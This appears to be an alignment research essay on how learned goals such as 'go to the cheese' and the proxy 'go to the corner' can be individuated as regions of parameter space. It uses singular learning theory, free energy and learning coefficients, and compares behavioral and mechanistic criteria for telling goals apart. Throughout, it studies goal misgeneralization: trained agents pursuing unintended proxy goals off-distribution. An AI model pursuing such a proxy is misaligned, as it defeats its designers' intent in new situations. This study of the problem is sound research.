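# Behavioral versus mechanistic individuation of learned goals in parameter space

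## How can a goal correspond to a region of parameter space?

Training adjusts a neural network's weights, a long list of numbers, until its outputs score well on training examples. Researchers often describe the trained network as having a goal. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, argue that training tends to produce an unintended goal because more settings of the weights lead to it than to the intended one. This argument needs a rule for sorting settings of the weights by goal. Behavioral individuation counts two networks as having the same goal when their outputs agree on a stated set of inputs, while mechanistic individuation requires that they compute their outputs in the same way or share the internal part that encodes the goal. Under either rule, the comparison relies on singular learning theory, which Sumio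 Watanabe has developed over more than two decades to describe how probability spreads over the weights of models such as neural networks.

### One reward, two goals

The usual example is a mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated mazes using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions earn. The original game puts the cheese at a random spot, but they always put it in the upper right corner during training, and the agent learned to go there. When they then moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and still went to the upper right corner, finding its way through unfamiliar mazes as competently as before.

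The cheese is in the corner in every training maze, so every reward the agent received fits both "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner". The first is the aligned objective, the goal the designers intended. The second is a proxy objective, a goal that earns similar reward in training but leads to different actions elsewhere. The two goals lead to different actions only on off-distribution inputs, which are of a kind that training did not contain, such as a maze with the cheese in the middle.

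Langosco and colleagues suggested that a proxy, such as reaching the corner, may be easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it uses features that are simpler or that the network's inductive biases favor (its built-in tendency to learn some solutions over others that fit the data equally well), or because it supplies reward more densely. They did not measure the simplicity of either goal, but they did vary the training data. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, which surprised them somewhat. In a companion experiment on a platform game, the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level instead of to a coin. Moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem. So the outcome depends on how much reward the agent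 loses in training by following the proxy, and apparently also on some bias toward the proxy when the agent loses little reward. Singular learning theory offers a way to quantify that bias.

### From weights to probabilities

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that one of these maze networks has about 3.5 million weights. If we write the weights as a list $w = (w_1, \dots, w_d)$, where $d$ is the number of weights, the whole network is a single point in a $d$-dimensional space. Parameter space, $W$, is the set of all such points. Training moves the network from one point to another.

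Each point in parameter space specifies a network that computes some function from inputs to outputs. The parameter-function map takes each point to its function, and many points can share one function. For example, many networks contain units that pass on positive signals unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights moves the point but leaves the network's output the same. A function therefore corresponds to a set of points, and some of these sets are far larger than others.

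The loss $L(w)$ measures how badly the network with weights $w$ performs, averaged over the training distribution (the kinds of input in training, weighted by how often they occur). For a network that classifies images, the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the right answer. For an agent that learns from reward, the counterpart is regret, which is the highest expected reward that any setting of the weights could achieve minus the expected reward at $w$. In practice, we compute the average over $n$ samples, $L_n(w)$.

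Bayesian statistics turns losses into probabilities. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameter space before any data come in; the bell-shaped distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting weights is a natural stand-in. Because the likelihood of $n$ independent samples is a product, and $L_n$ is an average of negative logarithms, the likelihood at $w$ equals $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Multiplying it by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the update on the data. For a region $U$, meaning any set of parameters whose total probability one wants to compare with another's, the unnormalized weight is

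$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

and its posterior probability is $Z_n(U)/Z_n(W)$. A region can get a large weight by containing points with very low loss. It can also get one by containing a great many points whose loss is nearly as low. This second route is why the single best point tells so little: as *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains, someone who draws a sample from the posterior lands in a given minimum with a probability proportional to the posterior integrated over the whole basin around it.

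The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its weight, $F_n(U) = -\log Z_n(U)$. A region with lower free energy is more probable, by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit of difference.

### The learning coefficient

How many points count as "nearly as low"? Take a local minimum of the loss, draw a small ball around it, and ask what volume of the ball has a loss within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does this volume, and the speed at which it shrinks is the quantity that matters. The form that Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives is

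$$\text{volume} \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(-\log \varepsilon)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It is called the local learning coefficient (LLC) when computed, as here, in a small neighborhood of one point in parameter space. The multiplicity $m$, a whole number, affects only a slowly varying factor.

The simplest case is a bowl-shaped loss, such as $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$. The points with loss below $\varepsilon$ form a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, so $\lambda = d/2$. The same is true of any isolated minimum that curves upward in every direction, and statistical models with this property are called regular. Each weight in a regular model adds one half to $\lambda$, so the number of weights measures the model's complexity.

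If a model has two weights and the loss is $w_1^2$, the second weight has no effect on the loss. The low-loss points then form a valley of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ instead of a disc, and $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of the regular value of 1. If the loss is $w_1^4$, the valley floor is flatter and $\lambda$ falls to 1/4. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, two valleys cross at the origin. $\lambda$ is 1/2 along both, but the multiplicity at the crossing is 2, so there is slightly more low-loss volume there. Models with such flat or crossing valleys are called singular. Larsson interprets $\lambda$ as half the codimension of the set of minima, which for the plain valley is half the number of directions in which a step raises the loss.

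Neural networks are singular because their weights can move in some directions without changing the network's predictions. Their learning coefficients can therefore be far below $d/2$, which makes a large difference to volume. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold leaves a region with $\lambda = 1/2$ with a tenth of its volume, but leaves a regular model with only ten weights ($\lambda = 5$) with one ten-billionth.

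In this theory, "simpler" always means having a lower learning coefficient $\lambda$, which describes the shape of the loss around a point. The simpler goal in this sense need not be the one that is easier to state. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" are about equally short in English, but their length doesn't affect which has the lower $\lambda$.

### The sample size at which the odds flip

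The learning coefficient enters the free energy by a short argument. Inside $U$, the factor $e^{-nL_n(w)}$ stays close to its peak value where the loss exceeds the minimum by less than about $1/n$, and it dies away quickly beyond that. The integral is therefore roughly the peak height times the volume of points within $1/n$ of the minimum. If $u$ is the minimum, this gives $e^{-nL_n(u)} \times n^{-\lambda}$. Taking minus the logarithm,

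$$F_n(U) \approx nL_n(u) + \lambda \log n.$$

Watanabe proved a rigorous version in which the next correction grows only like $\log\log n$ and the prior contributes at most a constant. For a regular model, the second term becomes $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, which is the penalty for extra parameters in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply the formula to alignment. They take two regions. One, $U$, surrounds a minimum $u$ that is simple but slightly inaccurate, and they call it misaligned. The other, $V$, surrounds a minimum $v$ that is accurate but complex, and they call it aligned. Let $\Delta L = L_n(u) - L_n(v)$ be the extra loss of the simple solution and $\Delta\lambda = \lambda(v) - \lambda(u)$ the extra complexity of the accurate one, both positive. Subtracting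 one free energy from the other gives the log-odds:

$$\log \frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx \Delta\lambda \,\log n \;-\; n\,\Delta L.$$

The term for complexity grows like $\log n$ and the term for accuracy grows like $n$, so accuracy wins in the end. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the critical sample size $n^*$:

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

The simple region has more posterior probability until the sample size reaches $n^*$, after which the accurate region has more. The change is sharp. With made-up values of 50 for $\Delta\lambda$ and 0.01 for $\Delta L$, $n^*$ is about 54,500. The simple region is then about $e^{41}$ times as probable as the accurate one at 50,000 samples, but the accurate region is about $e^{50}$ times as probable at 60,000. Researchers call such a jump a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with freezing or boiling.

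Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that a perfect specification is not enough. Even if the aligned solution is the only true optimum for the training data, the posterior can still concentrate on a simplification of it when the data are finite.

The original maze is a more extreme case than theirs. With the cheese always in the corner, the two goals earn exactly the same reward, so $\Delta L$ is zero and no critical sample size exists. If the corner-going networks have the lower learning coefficient, the odds in their favor grow as $n^{\Delta\lambda}$ without limit, so training on more mazes of the same kind makes the problem worse. Suppose instead that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes have the cheese in a random place, as in the environment of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), where the corner is the top left one. A network that always heads for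 the corner loses reward only in that fraction, so $\Delta L$ is proportional to $\alpha$. Halving $\alpha$ then slightly more than doubles the critical sample size, provided the two learning coefficients stay the same. This loosely fits the results of Langosco and colleagues, whose agents kept an imperfect proxy for a while and dropped it as the training levels became more varied, but nobody measured $\lambda$ in those experiments.

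Watanabe's formula is about predicting data, but the mouse learns from reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the formula to reinforcement learning, replacing loss with regret and samples with whole episodes, and tested its predictions in a gridworld version of the maze. Their main theorem requires an environment in which no episode can earn more than the optimal policy's expected return from the same starting state. Deterministic mazes meet this condition. At a minimum that is not the global optimum, the theorem also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to be verified case by case. A proxy that earns slightly less reward than the optimum sits at such a minimum. Elliott and colleagues also point out that a different prior can delay or remove the transition,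 and that they drop the lower-order terms without a theoretical justification, leaving whether this is reasonable to be settled by experiment. I would therefore use the formula for $n^*$ to see which way each quantity pushes the transition, but not to forecast when a given network will switch.

### Does training behave like a posterior?

Engineers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by sampling from a posterior. SGD estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, takes a short step downhill, and repeats. The odds above apply to real networks only if SGD ends up in a region about as often as posterior sampling would. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable parameters.

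The best-known evidence in favor comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020). Their paper *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* follows up an earlier, smaller comparison in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). In the central experiment, they trained a network a million times, starting from new random weights each time, to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 test images as a string of zeros and ones, and treated each of the roughly $10^{30}$ possible strings as a distinct function. For the Bayesian comparison, they estimated how often random weights that classify every training image correctly would produce each string, using an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

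The two sets of frequencies matched well. The same few tens of strings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and each string's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The agreement was similar for other architectures, datasets and variants of SGD.

The agreement between the two methods broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. The strings that both methods found then accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's. They explain the contrast by volume: the optimizer's peculiarities hardly matter when some functions occupy regions many orders of magnitude larger than others, but they do matter when the differences are smaller. Nobody knows which of these cases applies to the goals "corner" and "cheese".

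The experiment also does not test the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity, because every function in it has zero training error. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so two networks with identical strings could still act differently on off-distribution inputs, where differences between goals show up in behavior.

Theory partly supports this. Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise of the right size to each gradient step, eventually samples weights from the posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out assumptions under which ordinary SGD samples from a tempered posterior, where a temperature strengthens or weakens the preference for low loss. The assumptions are that the batches are small compared with the dataset and that the noise they introduce changes only slowly across parameter space. The learning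 rate, the batch size and the amount of data determine the temperature.

"After a long enough time" is a serious qualification. Mingard and colleagues warn that the time needed may be prohibitive, and their own runs stopped early. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that taking the noise to zero and then time to infinity need not give the same result as taking the limits in the reverse order. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) find that weights late in training diffuse more slowly than in ordinary random motion. They argue that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior that also reflects which regions it can reach, though this too depends on assumptions, including large batches. A region could therefore hold much of the posterior probability even though training rarely enters it.

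Larsson studies how the weights move after the loss has reached its minimum, when they can only drift among points of minimum loss. His analysis of Langevin dynamics suggests that the weights are pulled toward points with a lower learning coefficient, and that this pull grows without limit near those points. He does not prove that the process converges to the limit he describes. His results also require a smooth (real-analytic) loss, which excludes networks built from the units described above that output either zero or their input unchanged. They apply to a fixed dataset with a shrinking learning rate, whereas the free energy formula applies to a growing dataset.

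That last mismatch affects any use of $n^*$, because $n$ counts samples in the formula, while a training run has steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues adopt the hypothesis that later steps behave like larger $n$. They cite a 2025 study by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers first approached a solution with a lower estimated LLC and then moved to a more accurate one with a higher LLC. The formula predicts this order. Elliott and colleagues use the same analogy to generate predictions, and say that the relation between the posterior and the endpoints of SGD still lacks a formal account. The assumption is useful as a source of predictions to test, but supporting odds like $e^{41}$ to 1 would take much more than an analogy.

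### Where the goal comes in

Even if the assumption holds perfectly, the formula only compares regions and doesn't identify which region is a goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues ask the reader to think of one of their two neighborhoods as misaligned and the other as aligned, but the derivation doesn't use these labels. It would be equally valid if the labels were swapped, making the simple solution the aligned one.

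Each neighborhood is also small, covering only a ball around a single minimum. Networks that share a goal might fill one ball or be scattered over many, in which case we need a rule for combining the balls. A single ball might even contain networks that a careful observer would say have different goals, if they differ only on inputs that were absent from training.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* studies a network trained on mazes where the cheese appeared only within the top right five-by-five area. In test mazes, the network sometimes goes to the top right corner and sometimes to the cheese. One could classify it as pursuing the corner, the cheese, or a third goal that mixes the two, and each choice changes the regions whose free energies one compares.

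Langosco and colleagues met the same problem in the platform game. They acknowledged that other objectives might explain their agents' behavior. An agent that runs to the end of the level, for example, could be trying to move right or trying to reach the wall there. To find out which, they made the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Before that test, "move right" and "move to the wall" both matched the observed behavior. Whether they corresponded to one region or two depended entirely on the rule for telling goals apart, and the integral $Z_n(U)$ can be computed in either case.

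## What if a goal is defined by behavior?

Langosco and colleagues settled the question of the wall without looking inside the network. Behavioral individuation turns this kind of test into a definition. To get a region with a free energy out of it, one has to choose the inputs on which a network must act like an agent with the goal, the tolerance within which the outputs must match, and the policies that count as pursuing the goal at all. (A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation.)

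In symbols, let $\pi_w$ be the policy that the network with weights $w$ computes, $X$ the chosen inputs, $\delta$ the tolerance, and $\Pi_g$ the set of policies that count as pursuing goal $g$. The region for $g$ is

$$U_g = \{\, w \in W : \text{some } \pi \in \Pi_g \text{ has } \operatorname{dist}(\pi_w(x), \pi(x)) \le \delta \text{ for all } x \in X \,\}.$$

Here "dist" is any measure of how far apart two outputs are, such as the largest difference in the probability they give to any one action. Anyone who claims that the proxy's region is larger than the intended goal's region should state all three choices, because changing any of them can change which region is larger.

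### Why training inputs are not enough

The maze shrinks to something we can calculate by hand. Put a mouse in the middle of a corridor with three cells, and let $x = 1$ mean that the cheese is at the right end and $x = -1$ that it is at the left end. The mouse's network has a single hidden unit and computes the score

$$f_w(x) = d + a \tanh(bx + c),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The mouse goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. Parameter space has four dimensions. During training, the cheese is always at the right end.

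The weights $a = 0$, $d = 1$ (with any $b$ and $c$) give a constant score of 1, so this mouse always goes right. The weights $a = b = 1$, $c = d = 0$ give the score $\tanh(x)$, so this mouse goes to the cheese. Both go right in training. If $X$ contains only the training input, the regions for "go to the right end" and "go to the cheese" are the same set: all weights with $f_w(1) > 0$. Their free energies are equal under every prior and after any amount of training, so it makes no sense to ask which goal training favors.

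Adding $x = -1$ to $X$ splits the set in two. If each weight has an independent standard normal prior (a bell curve centered on zero), the networks that go right in both cases have about 39% of the prior probability, and those that go to the cheese have about 11%. Training rules out the other half, which go left when $x = 1$, leaving odds of about 3.6 to 1 in favor of the right end. These odds are specific to this prior and this tiny network and can't be applied to a real maze, but the example shows that a purely behavioral definition can give a definite answer once $X$ includes an off-distribution input.

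It is harder to decide which off-distribution inputs to include. A maze with no cheese doesn't test "go to the cheese", since that goal doesn't specify any behavior there, and a maze with two pieces of cheese splits the goal into more specific ones, such as "go to the nearest piece". The training data doesn't determine how many of these inputs to include, because it contains none of them.

### Why exact agreement is too strict

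In the corridor, only the sign of the score affects what the mouse does, so two networks can take the same actions with quite different scores. If we required identical scores instead, each input in $X$ would impose an equation on the four weights. The solutions of an equation usually form a surface, which has no volume, just as a line has no area. A set with zero volume has zero probability under any prior density, and infinite free energy. The same happens with networks that output probabilities if we require those probabilities to match exactly.

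The strictest version requires identical outputs on every possible input. The weights that meet it form a functional equivalence class. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, maps these classes for the corridor type of network with any number $h$ of hidden units:

$$f_w(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i).$$

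Swapping two hidden units preserves the function, because the order of a sum doesn't matter. Flipping the signs of $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ together also preserves it, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$ and the two minus signs cancel. For almost all weights, these two operations generate the whole class, a result that Farrugia-Roberts credits to Sussmann (1992). Such a class has $h! \times 2^h$ members, which is 8 for two hidden units and about 3.7 billion for ten. Almost all functions share this multiplier, so it mostly cancels when one compares goals. The members are isolated points, and their total volume is zero.

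The exceptions are networks with redundant units, which could compute the same function with fewer units. A unit with a zero outgoing weight $a_i$ contributes nothing, so its other two weights can take any value. A unit with a zero incoming weight $b_i$ adds only a constant, which the bias $d$ could supply. If two units have the same $b$ and $c$, or opposite ones, their combined contribution can be divided between them in any proportion. In each case, the weights can change continuously without changing the function. Farrugia-Roberts proves that any two such networks that compute the same function are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same, and that seven segments are enough if at least half of the units are redundant.

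The classes for the two mice in the corridor differ in dimension. The class of $\tanh(x)$ consists of two points, $(a,b,c,d) = (1,1,0,0)$ and its sign-flipped copy $(-1,-1,0,0)$. The class of the constant score 1 consists of two surfaces. On one, $a = 0$ and $d = 1$, with $b$ and $c$ free. On the other, $b = 0$, and $a$, $c$ and $d$ can vary as long as $d + a\tanh(c) = 1$. A mouse that always goes right doesn't need its hidden unit, so many settings of the unit's weights give the same score.

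Both classes still have zero volume in four dimensions, but allowing a tolerance makes their volumes positive. If the score can differ by up to $\delta$ on every input between −1 and 1, then as $\delta$ decreases, the volume around the constant function shrinks roughly as $\delta^2$ and the volume around $\tanh(x)$ as $\delta^4$. (With squared error as the loss, their learning coefficients are 1 and 2.) If the scores have to match only at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, that gives two conditions, so the volume for $\tanh(x)$ also shrinks as $\delta^2$. The choice of inputs therefore affects the relative size of the two volumes, as well as whether the two goals count as different.

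Farrugia-Roberts recommends approximate equality on relevant inputs as more practical, which means choosing a $\delta$ and an $X$. He also notes that networks with redundant units form a set of measure zero, so drawing weights at random has zero probability of producing one. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and it may tend toward such networks because the functions they compute need fewer units.

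### Why one goal covers many functions

Even if a functional equivalence class had volume, it would be too narrow to serve as a goal, because an agent can usually pursue the same goal in many ways. Suppose the mouse is in an empty room of five by five cells with the cheese in the top right cell, and a policy is optimal if it reaches the cheese in the fewest steps. In the top row the mouse must go right and in the right-hand column it must go up, but in each of the other 16 cells both moves are equally good. That gives $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ optimal policies, not counting those that choose between the two moves at random. Each is a different function with its own equivalence class. The region for "go to the cheese" includes all of these classes and the networks within $\delta$ of any of them.

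A goal that leaves many details open therefore includes more functions than one that prescribes every step, so a comparison of two goals partly measures how permissive each one is. The more permissive goal may still not have more volume, because the classes differ so much in size.

We could instead define the region by regret, so that a network counts as pursuing a goal if it earns nearly as much of that goal's reward on $X$ as the best policy would. This handles ties, because a mouse that wavers between equally good routes loses no reward. It also excludes a mouse that wants the cheese but keeps getting lost, and whether it should is a serious question.

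### Reasoning from behavior back to a goal

So far we have started with a goal and then considered policies. To say what goal a trained network has, we must start with its policy and infer the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the field that tries to recover a reward function from an agent's behavior, and its founders saw early on that the answer is not unique. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal if and only if, in every state, its action leads to next states that are at least as valuable on average as those any other action leads to. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, so adding two solutions or scaling one up gives another solution. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, since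 it makes every policy optimal.

Reward functions that produce the same behavior can look very different. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies them by the transformations that turn one into another without changing the behavior. The best known is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$, with zero for states that end the episode, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount rate, the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step it is delayed.

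In the earlier corridor example, the cheese is at the right end, where the episode stops. The mouse can start in any other cell, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The cheese reward is 1 for reaching the right end and 0 otherwise. We then apply potential shaping with $\Phi = 1$ in the middle and 0 at both ends.

| Move | Cheese reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left end to middle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle to right end | 1 | 0 |
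| Middle to left end | 0 | −1 |
| Into the wall at the left end | 0 | 0 |

Under the shaped reward, the mouse gets 0.9 for reaching the middle, loses 1 for turning back, and gets nothing for reaching the cheese. Yet always going right is the only optimal policy under both rewards, and a mouse that follows it from the left end gets the same discounted total, 0.9. The added terms cancel along any route, except for the $\Phi$ of the starting cell, which the mouse cannot influence.

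Potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so watching an optimal mouse could not distinguish these two rewards in any maze. A defender of the behavioral view can accept this and say that both rewards describe one goal. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity does no harm if all the candidate rewards lead to the same outcome.

Other ambiguities disappear only when the inputs change. Skalse and colleagues show that observing only an optimal agent's paths leaves the reward almost unconstrained in states the agent never visits. The main restriction is that the reward there can't be high enough to make leaving the path better than staying on it. In the corridor, the unvisited states include all those with the cheese on the left. They also show that if the reward may depend on the state a move leads to, a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly in one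 environment can take arbitrary expected values in another, wherever the same actions have different effects. More data from the original environment would not help, because these results already assume an infinite amount of it.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward.

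The mouse that always goes right could then care about nothing and have a planner that always outputs "go right". It could instead get a reward for each step to the right and greedily choose the step with the highest reward. Or it could dislike stepping to the right and have a planner that reliably picks the worst option. The last two mice behave identically in every possible corridor, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behavior unchanged.

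Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not rule out these degenerate pairs. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure the degenerate pairs are among the simplest, since each takes little more than a description of the policy. The sensible account of a human, with real preferences and specific biases, is longer. Part of their argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a reasonable one. They conclude that inferring preferences requires "normative assumptions", which observation cannot supply.

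They wrote about humans, but trained networks are imperfect too. The network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* sometimes goes to the corner and sometimes to the cheese. It could be a competent agent with a mixed goal, or a cheese-seeker that makes mistakes. A limit on regret decides such cases by assuming the agent is competent. This assumption seems to me a reasonable convention, and it enters the definition through $\Pi_g$. A behavioral definition of a goal therefore contains an assumption about the agent that its behavior can't confirm.

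Long before reinforcement learning, behaviorist philosophers held that to want something is just to be disposed to behave in certain ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) recounts the standard objection, due to Chisholm and Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if she knows what it is and has no stronger desire that conflicts with taking it. A desire leads to behavior only in combination with other mental states, so one can't define it by behavior alone.

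### The case for stopping at behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we attribute beliefs and desires by taking the "intentional stance". *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, explains this as treating an organism, or sometimes even a thermostat, as rational and as having beliefs relevant to its goals. We assume rationality from the start, and the assumption is justified because the resulting predictions are correct.

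In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that goals defined by behavior are more than a convenience for the observer. His example is a set of pictures, each with 900 black or white dots. A program printed the same five black bars in all of them and then added different amounts of random noise. One can always transmit a picture by listing all 900 dots, but when there is little noise, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. When the noise overwhelms the bars, describing them saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

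He thinks of beliefs in the same way, as real patterns in observable behavior. He contrasts this with Jerry Fodor's view that the pattern must ultimately be one of structures in the brain. By his standard, the mouse's goal is real because "it takes the shortest route to the cheese, with an occasional wrong turn" is far shorter than a list of its moves in thousands of mazes. He also allows the details to differ. If we care only that a picture shows bars with 25% noise, two pictures with different stray dots have the same pattern, much as two mice can share a goal and make different wrong turns.

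I find this persuasive as a defense of attributing goals at all, but it helps less in choosing between them. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it has a description shorter than the full list, and he expects there to be several such descriptions. "It goes to the cheese" and "it goes to the right end" both compress the training behavior very well. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs also compress a regular policy, since they are barely longer than its shortest description. Compression alone therefore doesn't give a region in parameter space the definite boundary it needs.

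The practical argument for the behavioral view is that a network affects the world only through its outputs. If two networks would act alike on every input they will ever receive, replacing one with the other would affect no one, so there seems to be no basis for calling one more dangerous. This is consistent with the skepticism about inner goals that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have expressed. However, testers can check only a sample of those inputs, and the ones that matter most may be ones that nobody thought of. A behavioral definition specifies what it would mean for two networks to differ on untested inputs, but it doesn't help us find out whether they do.

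### A machine that only looks things up

Block's own argument is against the idea that only behavior counts. He imagines that programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, and that a machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine will respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the list. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

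His argument is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. Suppose a table lists every combination of maze, cheese position and mouse position, along with the move a cheese-seeker would make in each. A machine that reads its moves from this table has the goal "go to the cheese" under any behavioral definition. Many people would say that the machine pursues nothing, and that the thinking about cheese was done by whoever filled in the table.

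Block himself considers the objection that no one could build the machine, roughly estimating the number of conversations at $10^{1500}$, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that behaviorists were making a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a merely possible machine is enough to refute. He also says that anyone who adds a condition that the system must avoid an explosive search has conceded his point, because the condition concerns internal processing. The condition might not even exclude every counterexample. He describes another machine that computes the paths of all the particles in your body and moves as you would. Its workload need not explode as the conversation goes on, and he doubts that it is intelligent either. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior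 and not because of its internal processes.

The size of the table matters more for regions in parameter space than it does to Block, because $W$ contains only the networks that fit a given architecture. A square maze with seven by seven junctions has about $2 \times 10^{19}$ layouts in which exactly one route connects any two junctions. A network with 3.5 million weights, at 32 bits each, stores about $10^8$ bits, which is too few for one entry per layout. A network in $W$ that finds the cheese in nearly all of these mazes must therefore exploit some regularity in them. Since $W$ already excludes the full table, the behavioral definition doesn't need an extra clause about internal processing to rule it out. Someone who compares volumes needs a rule that sorts the networks in $W$ usefully, and a machine outside $W$ is not a counterexample to such a rule. They don't have to claim that the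 word "goal" means behavior.

A network can still hold a smaller lookup table. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on partly random labels, for example, had to memorize the random ones. A maze network could likewise store the right moves for some familiar layouts and work out a route in the rest. On every input in $X$, it might behave the same as a network that works out every route, and behavioral individuation would then put the two in the same region. Someone who shares Block's intuition will want to separate them, and will have to say which internal differences count. They don't have to accept a single correct mechanism for seeking cheese, since Block himself insists that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be just as intelligent.

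## What if a goal is defined by internal mechanism?

Under mechanistic individuation, a maze network that looks up stored moves can have a different goal from one that works out a route each time, even if they always make the same moves. For two networks to have the same goal, a strict version requires them to run the same algorithm from input to output, while a looser version requires only that they share the part that represents what they pursue.

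### Running the same algorithm

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. On the strict version of the mechanistic definition, two parameters have the same goal only if their networks are strongly equivalent. We can illustrate this with four imaginary mice that live in mazes where exactly one route connects any two cells.

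| Mouse | Target | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cheese | Numbers every cell by its distance from the target, then steps to a lower number |
| B | Cheese | Blocks off dead ends until only the route to the target is left, then follows it |
| C | Cheese | Looks three steps ahead and heads for whichever cell is nearest the target in a straight line |
| D | Corner | Same as mouse A |

Mice A and B make the same move in every maze, but they run different algorithms, so the strict version gives them different goals.

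If an algorithm fixes its outputs, all the networks that run it behave alike, and the algorithm classes subdivide the behavioral ones. Let $U$ be the region of networks that move like A and B, and suppose that each of them runs exactly one of $k$ algorithms. If $A_i$ is the set of networks in $U$ that run algorithm $i$, the posterior weights add up:

$$Z_n(U) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} Z_n(A_i).$$

An algorithm can therefore never be more probable than the behavior it produces.

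But a loosely described algorithm may not determine its outputs. "Step to a neighboring cell that is closer to the cheese" allows only one move in these mazes, but it often allows two in the earlier five-by-five room. Networks that follow this rule could compute any of the optimal policies for that room, so the class of such networks is as broad as one defined by behavior.

The strict version seems too fine-grained for goals, because most people would say that A and B have the same goal but navigate differently.

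### Sharing the part that represents the goal

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues describe trained networks that are themselves optimizers. Such a network searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. That objective is a natural candidate for the goal component, and on the looser version two networks share a goal if they share it, however well or badly they plan. The four mice then fall into different groups:

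| Rule | Groups |
|---|---|
| Same moves when the cheese is always in the corner | A, B and D; C |
| Same moves in all mazes | A and B; C; D |
| Same algorithm | A; B; C; D |
| Same goal component | A, B and C; D |

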